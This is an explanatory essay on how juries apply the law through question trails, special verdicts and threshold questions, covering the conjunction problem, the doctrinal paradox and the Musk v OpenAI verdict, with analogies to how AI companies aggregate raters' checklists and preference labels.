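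New Zealand's appeal judges expect question trails to do more than explain the law. A 2019 judgment quoted in the Courts of New Zealand's *Question Trails* says they stop jurors being distracted into "prejudicial, sympathetic or other impermissible reasoning". The experiments on question trails mostly measure how well jurors understand the law, so they provide little evidence on whether the trails prevent such reasoning.

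### Knowing the rule and using it

A juror can recite the law of self-defence and still apply it wrongly. Researchers therefore test understanding in two ways. They ask people to recognise or restate the judge's instructions, and they give people a set of facts and ask how the instructions apply.

Giving jurors the judge's directions in writing helps them understand the directions, probably because they no longer have to remember them. The best-known English result comes from Cheryl Thomas's 2010 study, described in the Scottish Government's research review, *Methods of conveying information to jurors*. Thomas showed an hour-long trial on video to 243 people who had reported for jury service in Winchester but had not sat on a case. They then deliberated in groups of nine to twelve. Of those who had only heard the self-defence direction, 31% correctly answered both questions about it, compared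 with 48% of those who also had it in writing. Even with the written direction, more than half got at least one question wrong.

Four other studies tested both kinds of knowledge:

- Semmler and Brewer (2002), in *Using a flow-chart to improve comprehension of jury instructions*, had 234 mock jurors listen to a short case summary and a judge's directions on self-defence. Some also had a flowchart.
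- Ede and Goodman-Delahunty showed 183 Australians an hour-long trial and gave them a written summary of the law, a question trail or nothing.
- Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, compared standard instructions, plain language, a checklist and "fact-based" questions among 1,007 people called for jury service in Victoria. Fact-based questions are a question trail that builds the law into questions about the facts of the case.
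- Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Fact-Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, tested people who had just served on real juries. They compared 287 jurors from 45 New Zealand trials that used fact-based questions with 176 jurors from 41 Australian trials that used standard instructions.

| Study | Aid | Recalling or restating the law | Applying the law |
|---|---|---|---|
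| Semmler and Brewer | Flowchart | Better | No reliable gain |
| Ede and Goodman-Delahunty | Written summary | Better | No reliable gain |
| Ede and Goodman-Delahunty | Question trail | Little difference | Better |
| Spivak and colleagues, 2019 | Fact-based questions | Better than standard instructions, but so were plain language and the checklist | Better on true/false questions before deliberation, and on multiple-choice questions after it |
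| Spivak and colleagues, 2020 | Fact-based questions | No difference | Better |

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's results are the most striking because the better aid depended on how hard the question was. People with the written summary did better than people with the question trail on simple questions about what the law was, but only the question trail helped with the harder ones. The researchers suspected that the summary worked only by letting people reread the text. Their test was true or false, however, so someone guessing would have got about half the answers right.

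The 2020 study's results agree with theirs and come from real jurors. But the New Zealand and Australian jurors heard different trials. The researchers adjusted for trial length, the readability of the instructions and the jurors' education, though other differences between the two countries' court systems could also have affected the results.

The flowchart is the only exception to the pattern. Semmler and Brewer's mock jurors applied the law poorly with or without it. The Scottish Government reports that, among those who heard the judge, jurors with the flowchart did somewhat better on new scenarios, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

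### Question trails that stayed on the table

Several experiments found no benefit. Ogloff gave question trails to some of 545 mock jurors, who watched a two-and-a-half-hour trial and deliberated for up to two hours. The trails did not improve their understanding. Ogloff and another researcher watched recordings of the deliberations and found that few of the juries had used the trails.

Dann and colleagues found something similar when they gave twenty juries a decision tree for weighing DNA evidence. Only seven used it. Two tried to work through the questions in order, but both gave up about halfway, when they started talking about other evidence. The story model would predict roughly this, since people building a story want to talk about whatever comes next in it.

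In both experiments, the spoken instructions were written without the question trail in mind. The Scottish Government concludes that judges need to explain the document and link their directions to it. English and New Zealand judges already do this, so question trails may work better in their courts than in the experiments.

Essex and Goodman-Delahunty also found no improvement in an experiment with 236 people called for jury service in Sydney. This is probably because the law in their sexual assault trial was fairly easy and scores were high in every group, which left little room for them to rise.

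The Scottish Government gives all three null results limited weight because of weaknesses like these, but it is a little too forgiving of the positive results. It criticizes the Sydney experiment partly because the judge never mentioned the question trail, although the judge didn't mention it in Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment either, which the government counts among the better designed. Wiener and colleagues tested 665 mock jurors on a death penalty case and found that a question trail improved their understanding, but that rewriting the instructions in plain language improved it more. Their trail apparently left some difficult terms unexplained, such as "mitigating factor".

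### Did the verdicts get any better?

Trood, Spivak and Ogloff studied 45 New Zealand trials and 41 matched Australian ones. They expected judges to agree with the jury's verdict more often when the jury had received fact-based questions, but they didn't find this. Jurors with those questions were rated higher for understanding the judge's instructions, though, and higher ratings were associated with more agreement between judge and jury.

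The null result is only weak evidence that the questions have no effect, because it comes from comparing 45 trials with 41. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's American study, published in 1966, found that judges agreed with 78% of jury verdicts in criminal trials. If the rate was similar here, the questions would have had to raise agreement by about 18 percentage points, to 96%, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Few people would expect a sheet of questions to have that large an effect.

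Agreement with the judge is also a poor measure of this kind of benefit. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, points out that judges and juries disagree mostly when the evidence is ambiguous enough to justify either verdict. A juror who perfectly understands question 5 may still disagree with the judge about whether Smith's slap was reasonable.

### Raters with a checklist and the last word

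Suppose an AI company gives its raters a checklist for medical answers but still asks each rater for one overall score. The checklist works like a question trail if the company never collects the raters' ticks, and more like a general verdict with written questions if it stores them with the score.

The jury experiments suggest that many raters could pass a quiz on such a company's guidelines and still approve the ibuprofen answer that never mentions bleeding. Planted answers with known faults would test them better.

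The wording probably matters as well. In the 2019 experiment, fact-based questions helped people apply the law on true/false items more than the checklist did, although both helped people restate it. For the patient on warfarin, a rater asked "Is the answer safe?" has to work out what safety requires, whereas "Does the answer warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding?" states the requirement. Judges can write new questions for each trial, but a company with a hundred thousand prompts would need a less laborious way to produce them, and some of the questions would contain mistakes.

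Those mistakes would be hard to detect by measuring agreement between raters, which is convenient for companies to do. If the checklist leaves out drug interactions, raters who follow it faithfully may all approve the dangerous answer, which would raise agreement while lowering accuracy. The English defendant similarly complained that everyone who had to decide was given the same wrong question.

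Raters may also get less out of a checklist than jurors do, because raters usually work alone. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of fifty real civil juries in Arizona, all of which had written instructions. When a juror got the law wrong, another juror corrected the mistake about half the time. In an earlier mock-jury study by Phoebe Ellsworth, where jurors had no written instructions, they corrected such mistakes 12% of the time. The cases and methods differed, so written instructions may not explain the whole gap, but a text that everyone can point to would plausibly help settle an argument. A rater who misreads the checklist while working alone has nobody to correct the mistake. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's jurors didn't deliberate either, and the question trail still helped them, so a solitary rater should get some of the benefit.

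## Why can the answers add up to a result that few people accept?

Question trails and special verdict forms both take people through a decision one question at a time, but the separate answers don't always add up to the right result. A juror can say yes to every element of a claim and still think the whole claim is probably false. A jury can also vote yes on every element when most of its members think the plaintiff should lose. Both can happen even when nobody is confused or biased, so clearer questions won't prevent them.

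### Three likely facts can make an unlikely claim

Suppose a juror in the maid's case thinks there is a 60% chance that her employer made a defamatory statement, a 60% chance that it injured her, and a 60% chance that he acted with malice. All three pass the preponderance standard. If they are independent, so that learning one would tell the juror nothing about the others, the chance that all three are true is:

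0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

This juror thinks there is a 78% chance that at least one element is false, yet has to answer yes three times on a special verdict form. The maid then wins unless the employer proves that the statement was true. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. A conjunction is a statement that is true only if all its parts are true.

*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces the difficulty to two rules that many scholars read into the law. The first is that a plaintiff who proves every element wins, and the second is that a plaintiff wins only if the whole claim is more likely than not. Our juror can't follow both. With four independent and equally likely elements, each would have to be more than 84% likely for the whole claim to be more than 50% likely.

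Some scholars keep the rule about elements and give up the rule about the whole claim. Charles Nesson argued in 1985 that deciding element by element picks out the most probable story. If a juror is 70% sure that a defendant was at fault and 60% sure that the fault caused the injury, the chance of both is 42%, which is higher than the chance of fault alone (28%), causation alone (18%) or neither (12%). Schwartz and Sober answer that the defendant should win if any of the other three stories is true, and together those have a 58% chance. Levmore (2001) offers a more practical defence in *Conjunction and Aggregation*. A plaintiff has to persuade several jurors of the same set of facts, which is hard, and a lenient rule about the whole claim makes up for that difficulty.

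Others would replace ordinary probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose 1977 book started the modern debate, thought it suited recurring events and not the reconstruction of a single past one. Kevin Clermont prefers multivalent logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) also presents this logic as the solution. On this approach a claim is as strong as its weakest element, so three elements at 60% make a claim at 60%. Schwartz and Sober object that Clermont gets this result by treating every element except the weakest as certain. The objection is strong when the doubt is about what happened, because the employer either spoke to the country club's manager or didn't, even though malice may come in degrees.

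Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo propose that jurors compare the two sides' explanations as wholes and choose the more plausible one, much as the story model describes. Schwartz and Sober argue, in that article and again in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, that this doesn't avoid the problem. The winning explanation must still include every element, so jurors have to judge both the parts and the whole.

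Schwartz and Sober's own answer, taken from a 1986 essay by Dale Nance, is simpler. The plaintiff must prove every element to win, but that is not sufficient, because jurors must also believe the claim as a whole. Schwartz and Sober checked this against model jury instructions from American states and federal circuits. Only 11 of 47 jurisdictions in civil cases, and 15 of 45 in criminal cases, told jurors to decide for the plaintiff or prosecution on the elements alone. This answer works well for a general verdict. It helps much less with a pure special verdict, where nobody asks jurors about the whole claim, and Schwartz and Sober accept that such forms leave it ambiguous whether proving the elements is enough.

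They also think the usual arithmetic exaggerates the problem, because the elements of a claim are rarely independent. The general rule for two facts is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

An employer who bore the maid malice is more likely to have said something defamatory about her, and a defamatory statement makes an injury more likely. If three elements were each 60% likely and so closely connected that they were either all true or all false, the whole claim would also be 60% likely. Real claims fall somewhere between this case and one in which the elements are independent.

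How much this helps depends on how jurors read the questions. The maid's form asked whether "the defamatory statement" had injured her. A juror may assume the statement was made and report only how likely it was to have injured her. In that case the 60% is the probability of B given A, and three such answers multiply to exactly 21.6%, however closely the elements are connected. Well-drafted questions that build on one another encourage this reading.

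### How the maid's jurors' answers fitted together

A similar calculation is possible for the 71 mock jurors in *Diverging Decisions?* who answered the maid's four questions separately. It multiplies shares of jurors instead of one juror's degrees of belief.

| Question | Answered for the maid, out of all 71 | Answered for the maid, out of those who had done so on every earlier question |
|---|---|---|
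| Defamatory statement? | 48 (67.6%) | 48 of 71 (67.6%) |
| Injury? | 48 (67.6%) | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Malice or recklessness? | 35 (49.3%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |
| Was it true? ("No" helps her) | 59 (83.1%) | 27 of 34 (79.4%) |
| Percentages multiplied | 18.7% | 38.0% |

If the answers had been independent, about 13 of the 71 jurors would have found for her, but 27 did. Jurors who found a defamatory statement nearly always found an injury too. This is surely due in part to the logic of the questions, since a statement that nobody made can't hurt anyone. Some jurors may also have favored one side throughout.

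Only 49.3% answered the malice question in her favour. Even if all of them had also favoured her on every other question, her share would have been about 27 points below the 76% in the other groups. The way the answers combined therefore can't explain most of the 38-point gap.

The maid was one vote short of the 36 she needed for a majority on malice, and clear majorities favoured her on the other three questions. If one of the jurors who had rejected only malice had changed that answer, a judge who counted the votes question by question would have found for her, although only 28 of the 71 jurors had given all the answers she needed.

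### Three raters who contradict themselves as a group

The smallest example involves three people. Suppose three raters judge a medical answer, and all agree that it is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each rater is consistent, the group votes two to one that the answer is accurate, two to one that it is safe, and two to one that it is unacceptable.

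Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the standard version, in which three judges vote on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable. The paradox also arises outside courts. In *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), voters decide whether to deploy a network protocol that must be both secure and scalable. A third of them think it is both, and the rest reject it but disagree about which requirement it fails.

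Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the example into a general problem, now usually called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no method of combining people's answers can satisfy all of these conditions when the questions include two separate facts and their combination:

- It works for any consistent set of answers that people might give.
- It counts everyone equally.
- It settles each question using only the votes on that question, and treats every question in the same way.
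- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes the proof as the start of a fast-growing field. It also clarifies the available choices. A company can work out acceptability from the votes on accuracy and safety, but then it ignores the votes on acceptability, which breaks the third condition. It can instead count only the votes on acceptability, but then the group has no view on accuracy or safety, which breaks the fourth.

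How often the contradiction occurs is less clear. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it uncertain whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice, though List had already worked out conditions under which it becomes almost certain or almost impossible. For example, suppose each rater has a 65% chance of finding an answer accurate and an independent 65% chance of finding it safe, and so a 42% chance of accepting it. Three raters will contradict themselves as a group about 13% of the time. With 101 raters the figure is over 90%, because it becomes nearly certain that most raters will find the answer accurate, most will find it safe, and most will reject it. If both chances were 80%, each rater would have a 64% chance of accepting the answer, and a large group would hardly ever contradict itself. Companies often hire more raters to reduce noise, which in the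 65% case would make the contradiction more likely.

### Iuliano's case against the special verdict

*Jury Voting Paradoxes* (Iuliano, 2014) applies both problems to juries. In one example, six jurors decide a contract claim with five elements. Five of the jurors each reject a different element, and the sixth accepts them all. Every element passes by five votes to one, so under a special verdict the judge finds for the plaintiff. Under a general verdict, the same jurors would find for the defendant, also by five to one.

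This can't happen if the jury must be unanimous on every question, since each juror then accepts every element. But Iuliano counted 27 states that allowed civil verdicts without unanimity, and some courts explicitly allow a different majority to decide each question. In Fritz v. Wright, a Pennsylvania case about a man who hurt his shoulder in a fall, ten of the twelve jurors had to agree. Ten agreed that his own carelessness was not a substantial cause, and a different ten agreed on damages of $51,300. The state's supreme court held that any ten jurors could decide each question. Courts in Louisiana, Nebraska and New Jersey have ruled the same way.

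Fritz is a milder case than Iuliano suggests. Two groups of ten drawn from twelve people share at least eight members, so at least eight jurors supported every answer, which is most of the jury but fewer than the ten Pennsylvania requires. Iuliano says that the defendant would have won under a general verdict, but an eight-to-four split would have produced no verdict. A juror who rejected $51,300 may only have wanted a different sum.

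Iuliano also addresses the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg set out in 1961. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but absurd to believe that they all will. The conjunction problem has the same structure, and it can arise even when jurors are unanimous. Iuliano imagines a juror who is 55% sure of each of five independent elements. That juror answers yes to all five but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the defendant is liable. A juror who is 99% sure of each element would give the same answers on the form.

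Iuliano proposes a remedy for each paradox. To prevent the discursive dilemma, the form would instruct any juror who votes no on one element to vote no on all the later ones. The last vote then becomes a vote on the whole claim. The lottery paradox is harder to prevent. A judge could multiply the jurors' probabilities, but people are bad at stating probabilities, so Iuliano would also ask the jury for the overall result. This would replace the special verdict with a general verdict accompanied by written questions.

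This only works if judges also change how they handle contradictions. Rule 49(b) lets a judge follow the written answers and override the verdict, and Iuliano says judges should never do that. A jury that accepts every element but finds for the defendant may have reasoned correctly. The judge should explain the conflict and let the jurors either correct a mistake or return the same form. The opposite contradiction, a verdict for the plaintiff with a "no" on a required element, is always an error.

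One of several replies is that Iuliano's figures treat the elements as independent, which Schwartz and Sober think is usually wrong. Iuliano concedes the assumption in a footnote but says the paradox still arises unless the elements are completely linked. That is true for some jurors, but not necessarily for those in the example. A juror who is 60% sure of each of two elements will think the whole claim more likely than not if they think the second would be more than 83% likely given the first.

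The lottery paradox also implies that special verdicts will help plaintiffs, as Lombardero predicted, but the opposite happened in the maid's case. Schwartz and Sober knew of no study in which juries had found for undeserving plaintiffs because they judged the elements separately.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the jurors' opinion of the result should count. Iuliano assumes that a judgment most jurors would reject is a failure. The judge in the Munafo case thought that the jury's job was to find the facts, which would make the jurors' opinion of who should win irrelevant. An AI company has to decide whether its raters' opinion of the combined result counts before it can say which way of combining their answers is correct.

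### Combine the criteria first, or the raters?

The company can combine the three raters' judgments in two ways. It can count the raters who think the answer is both accurate and safe. Only one of the three does, so the company rejects the answer. Or it can take the majority view on each criterion and accept the answer if it passes both. Most raters find the answer accurate and most find it safe, so the company accepts it.

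Counting criterion by criterion has an advantage if each question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, because a rater's sound judgment about safety still counts when that rater is wrong about accuracy. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of being right on each question. The table shows the chance that the company accepts an answer under each method.

| What the answer is really like | Majority on each criterion, then combine | Combine within each rater, then majority |
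|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe | 61% | 49% |
| Accurate but unsafe | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Taking a majority on each criterion accepts more good answers, but also more bad ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For jokes or travel tips, the company would probably prefer a majority on each criterion. If the answer is about warfarin, six extra unsafe answers in every hundred may be too many. The company could also take the majority on accuracy but require all three raters to agree on safety. That would cut the share of unsafe answers accepted to 2%, but it would accept only 27% of the good ones.

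These figures are correct only if the raters make mistakes independently. If none of the three raters knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, they will all call the answer safe, and counting their votes in a different order won't correct the error.

### Passing every test or adding up points

The order in which the answers are combined matters because the company requires a yes on both criteria. If it added and averaged points instead, the order would make no difference. With one point per criterion, the three raters give the answer 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33. Averaging each criterion first gives 0.67 for accuracy and 0.67 for safety, which also add up to 1.33.

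Adding up points avoids the contradiction, but it lets a strength make up for a failure, which is how the ibuprofen answer without the bleeding warning got two out of three. Weighting the points can bring this rule closer to one that requires a pass on every criterion. Suppose safety is worth three points, accuracy and responsiveness are worth one each, and the pass mark is four. An unsafe answer can score at most two, so to pass, an answer must be safe and meet at least one of the other criteria. With a pass mark of five, it must meet all three.

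Averaging across raters can still undo this. If only one of three raters notices the missing warning, the scores are 5, 5 and 2. The average is 4, and the dangerous answer passes. Majority voting would pass it too, in either order. A company that wants a single rater's objection to count has to write a separate rule, such as sending the answer to a pharmacist.

Totals for each criterion also don't show how each rater answered. Suppose two raters find an answer both accurate and safe, and the third finds it neither. The totals are two out of three for each criterion, as in the earlier table, but two raters accept the answer instead of one. If the company keeps only the totals, it can't tell these cases apart or later change how it combines the raters' answers.

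The conjunction problem gets worse as a rubric gets longer. A rater who is 80% sure that an answer meets each of ten independent criteria will tick all ten boxes, although the chance that it meets them all is about 11%. Iuliano's hybrid form would expose this problem, because the rater also gives an overall judgment. A rater who ticks all ten boxes and then chooses "unacceptable" could have small doubts about the criteria that add up, or could have noticed a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

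### Preference labels have the same problem

Pooling judgments is just as hard when raters only compare answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that training a reward model on comparisons from people who disagree amounts to holding an election. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it can assign, the standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

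Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. The two rules can put different answers first. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative | Majority contests won |
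|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

A reward model trained on all the votes would score B highest, while one trained on majority labels would score A highest. The two raters who put A last may have had a good reason, such as a missing warning about bleeding, and majority labels lose that information. But Halpern and colleagues note a classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland answers nobody minds over distinctive ones some people love.

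Majority preferences can even form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with three voters in which most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. It also notes that similar problems arise when people pool judgments instead of preferences, as the three raters did.

If each rater makes a single comparison, an even split could mean that nobody cares much or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out what mix of opinions the raters hold, as long as the company records that both came from the same person.

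## What happens when one answer can end the task?

In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of evidence about whether the people running OpenAI had betrayed the charity they helped found. The jurors then received a form with eight questions, the first of which asked whether Elon Musk had waited too long to sue. They decided in less than two hours that he had. That ended their work, so they never said whether anyone had betrayed the charity.

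A threshold question is one whose answer can make all the later questions unnecessary. It saves time, and sometimes there is no point in going further. But stopping early leaves the later questions unanswered, and people who notice that one answer is quicker may start to give it more often. Survey researchers have good evidence of this second effect, while the evidence from juries is weaker. Raters face threshold questions too, often hundreds of times a week.

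### Eight questions about OpenAI

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that he accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, of breaking a charitable trust by moving its technology and staff into a for-profit business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use money for the charitable purpose it was given for. Musk also accused Microsoft, which invested $13 billion, of helping them.

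Musk sued in time only if he learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, or after November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). He testified that he realised what had happened only in late 2022, when he heard of a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide before trial whether he sued in time, because the answer depended on disputed facts. Three of the jury's eight questions dealt with this issue, and Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, expected the jurors to find them hard.

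All nine jurors agreed. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but Michigan Public (2026) quotes her saying she had always intended to accept the verdict. She dismissed the claims immediately.

| Issue | The jury's answer |
|---|---|
| Did Musk sue OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late? | Yes |
| Did he sue Microsoft too late? | Yes |
| Did Altman and Brockman break a charitable trust? | None |
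| Did they unjustly enrich themselves? | None |
| Did Microsoft help them? | None |
| Did Musk's own misconduct ("unclean hands") defeat his claims? | None |

The lawyers on both sides concluded more from the verdict than it supports. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters the jurors had found that Musk's claims were "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. The jurors presumably rejected Musk's account of when he found out, but they made no finding about OpenAI's mission. Steven Molo, for Musk, said he believed his client would have won on the charitable trust if the jury had reached that question. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports both reactions. The verdict is equally consistent with either lawyer being right about the breach.

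Law360 began its report with the news that the jury had cleared OpenAI and its executives of breaching the trust, and explained only in the next paragraph that this was because the time limit had passed. A spreadsheet entry of "liable: no" would leave out that reason.

The jury's speed could have several explanations. The evidence about timing may have been one-sided. A threshold question also makes agreement easier, because a juror who thought Altman had broken the trust and a juror who thought he hadn't could both say that Musk was late. Jurors who simply wanted Musk to lose could have chosen the first answer that produced that result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the completed form has answers only to the questions about time limits, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

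### Why ask about the time limit first?

The Ringer (2026) reports that Savitt defended time limits in his closing argument by saying that evidence gets lost and people forget. His team had counted 150 to 200 times in the trial when a witness couldn't remember something, nearly all of them on Musk's side. The Ringer also reports that both sides had agreed to the verdict form in advance.

That is an argument for having a time limit. The argument for putting the time-limit question first on the form is that, if Musk sued too late, he would lose however jurors answered the other questions. Jurors would spend days on hard questions whose answers had no legal effect. They might also find that Altman had betrayed a charity in a case he won, and a winning party usually can't appeal an unwelcome finding.

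The order saved less time in this case than it might have, because the jurors had already heard three weeks of evidence on everything except remedies. The judge was hearing evidence on remedies without them, and an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations was an hour into his testimony when the clerk announced that the jury had finished. To save the three weeks, the court would have needed a separate trial on timing. Much of the same evidence would have come up there anyway, since it is difficult to decide when someone learned of a breach without hearing what happened.

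The disadvantage appears if the threshold answer is wrong. Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because timing was a question of fact and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The Ringer also called a reversal unlikely. If the appeal court did reverse, it would have no finding on the breach to rely on. Gonzalez Rogers heard all the evidence, and since the jury was only advisory, she could in principle make the missing findings herself. After an ordinary jury trial, the parties would probably have to hold a new trial with new jurors.

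### When the maid's case went to 49 juries

One trial can't show whether the order of the questions influenced the answer. *Diverging Decisions?* comes closer to showing this with a second experiment on the maid's defamation case. In that experiment, a "no" to the first question was supposed to end the form.

The researchers recruited 300 people and analysed data from 220 of them, in 49 juries. The exclusions included juries in which several members fell asleep or refused to deliberate, and individuals who misidentified the plaintiff's ethnicity. About half of the participants were University of Wyoming students earning course credit, and the others came through the classified-ads website Craigslist and earned $40. Everyone took part by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic.

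Jurors listened to a recording of a mock trial lasting an hour and a quarter, with photographs of the people speaking. It had lawyers' statements, testimony from the maid and her former employer, a character witness for her and two witnesses for him. Each juror then privately chose a winner or answered "unsure", and the groups deliberated with one of two forms:

- The general form asked the jury to name the winner. The jury had to be unanimous, and the researchers counted it as hung if it had not agreed within 30 minutes.
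- The split form asked the same four questions as in the first experiment, about a defamatory statement, injury, malice and truth. After each answer, the jury recorded how many members agreed with the majority, listed the evidence it had relied on and briefly explained its reasons. A jury that answered no to the first question was meant to skip the other three.

| | General form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
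| Juries | 22 | 27 |
| Jurors who favoured the employer before deliberating | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| Juries that found for the employer | 9 (40.9%) | 25 (92.6%) |
| Juries that found for the maid | 5 (22.7%) | 2 (7.4%) |
| Hung juries | 8 (36.4%) | Not possible |

The two sets of jurors started with similar opinions, so the difference arose during deliberation. Jurors using the split form were also more likely to move from the maid's side to her employer's. But *Diverging Decisions?* tested this shift by treating jurors as separate observations, even though members of one jury share a verdict. This result therefore deserves less confidence than its statistics suggest.

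Much of the gap between 41% and 93% comes from the eight hung juries. A jury with the split form could not hang, because a majority was enough to answer each question. The researchers left out hung juries when they tested the difference. Of the remaining 14 juries with the general form, nine (64%) found for the employer.

Fisher's exact test, which works out how often chance alone would produce a table this lopsided, gave a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The maid's odds of winning with the split form were about 0.15 times her odds with the general form, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.13. That range includes 1, which would mean that the form made no difference.

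The p-value and the interval seem to contradict each other because they treat results in the opposite direction differently. The probability of a result this bad for the maid, or worse, is about 0.035. The p-value adds only opposite results that are at least as improbable as the observed one, and there are none, so it stays at about 0.035. The interval in effect doubles this to 0.07. The evidence is therefore borderline, and it depends on leaving out the hung juries. If we count them as juries that didn't find for the maid, she won 5 of 22 with one form and 2 of 27 with the other, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.22.

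It is much clearer that the split form produced more outright wins for the employer, but the cause is hard to identify because the experiment changed several things together. Juries with the split form answered separate questions, named no winner, gave reasons, voted by majority and could stop early. Giving reasons is probably not the main cause, since writing them seemed to make little difference in the first experiment. Majority voting could easily have turned would-be hung juries into wins for the employer. Because hung juries recorded how many members favoured each side, a fairer comparison could apply majority rule to both forms.

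### Did the early exit hurt the maid?

Of the 27 juries with the split form, 17 (63%) answered no to the first question and so rejected the claim at once, compared with 32% of the individual jurors in the first experiment. Answering no saved those jurors no work, but it spared the juries in the second experiment three more questions, each with votes to count, evidence to list and an explanation to write.

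The second experiment doesn't establish that juries answered "no" to finish early, because it also had a longer trial, defence witnesses and deliberation, any of which could have produced more "no" answers. Of the ten juries that answered "yes" to the first question, only two went on to find for the maid. If all 27 juries had continued and voted like those ten, she would have won about five cases, which is close to her record with the general form. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the juries that answered "yes" were presumably more sympathetic to her than the rest.

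At least four juries kept answering questions after a "no" that should have ended their task. Only ten juries said yes to the first question, but twelve answered the questions about injury and malice, and fourteen answered the one about truth. Two juries answered only the first and last questions.

Those two may have seen a connection between the questions that the form left out. A jury might think that the employer's remark was true and therefore not defamatory, and answer no to the first question for a reason that belongs to the fourth. Of the fourteen juries that gave an answer about truth, ten decided that the statement was true. If some of the juries that stopped also thought it was true, their forms show which question the claim failed on but not why. When questions overlap, the answer to a threshold question can hide a reason that belongs to a later one.

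Jurors with the split form were more confident in their group's verdict, by a bit less than half a standard deviation. Hung juries could explain this too. The measure combined confidence, perceived fairness of the trial, and agreement with the group's verdict, and agreement counted for most of it. More than a third of the juries with the general form had no verdict to agree with. In the first experiment, where everyone decided alone, the form made no difference to confidence.

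The plaintiff was Ana Velasquez for some juries and Jennifer Becker for others, and the name and photograph had no detectable effect on verdicts. But jurors viewed Becker more favourably after using the general form, and her employer more favourably after using the split form. Their views of Velasquez and her employer didn't depend on the form.

### Trials that stop halfway

Courts can also build a threshold into the trial itself, which lawyers call bifurcation. In an injury case, the judge may first hold a trial on who was at fault and hear evidence about the injuries only if the defendant loses.

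Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan studied split trials in a federal court in Illinois, where judges could have fault decided before damages in personal injury cases. In *Split Trials and Time Saving* (1963), they estimated that splitting saved about a fifth of the trial time. Most of the saving came from cases that never needed the second stage, because the defendant had won or the parties settled once they knew who was at fault. Defendants also won more often in split trials. But judges chose which trials to split, so those cases may have differed from the others to begin with.

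Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens avoided that problem in *An Experimental Investigation of Procedural Issues in Complex Tort Trials* (1990). They gave mock juries the same toxic tort case, in which people blame a company's chemicals for their illnesses, and varied whether the juries decided all the issues at once or in stages. Plaintiffs were less likely to win when juries decided in stages, but those who did win received more money.

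One explanation for both results is compromise. A jury that hears everything together and has doubts about fault can still find for the plaintiff but award less. If it must decide fault separately, it can't make that compromise, so its doubts lead to a loss for the plaintiff. Juries that do find fault have fewer doubts, and so less reason to reduce the award. Sympathy could also explain why plaintiffs lose more often, because jurors who have not yet heard about the injuries have less reason to feel sorry for the plaintiff.

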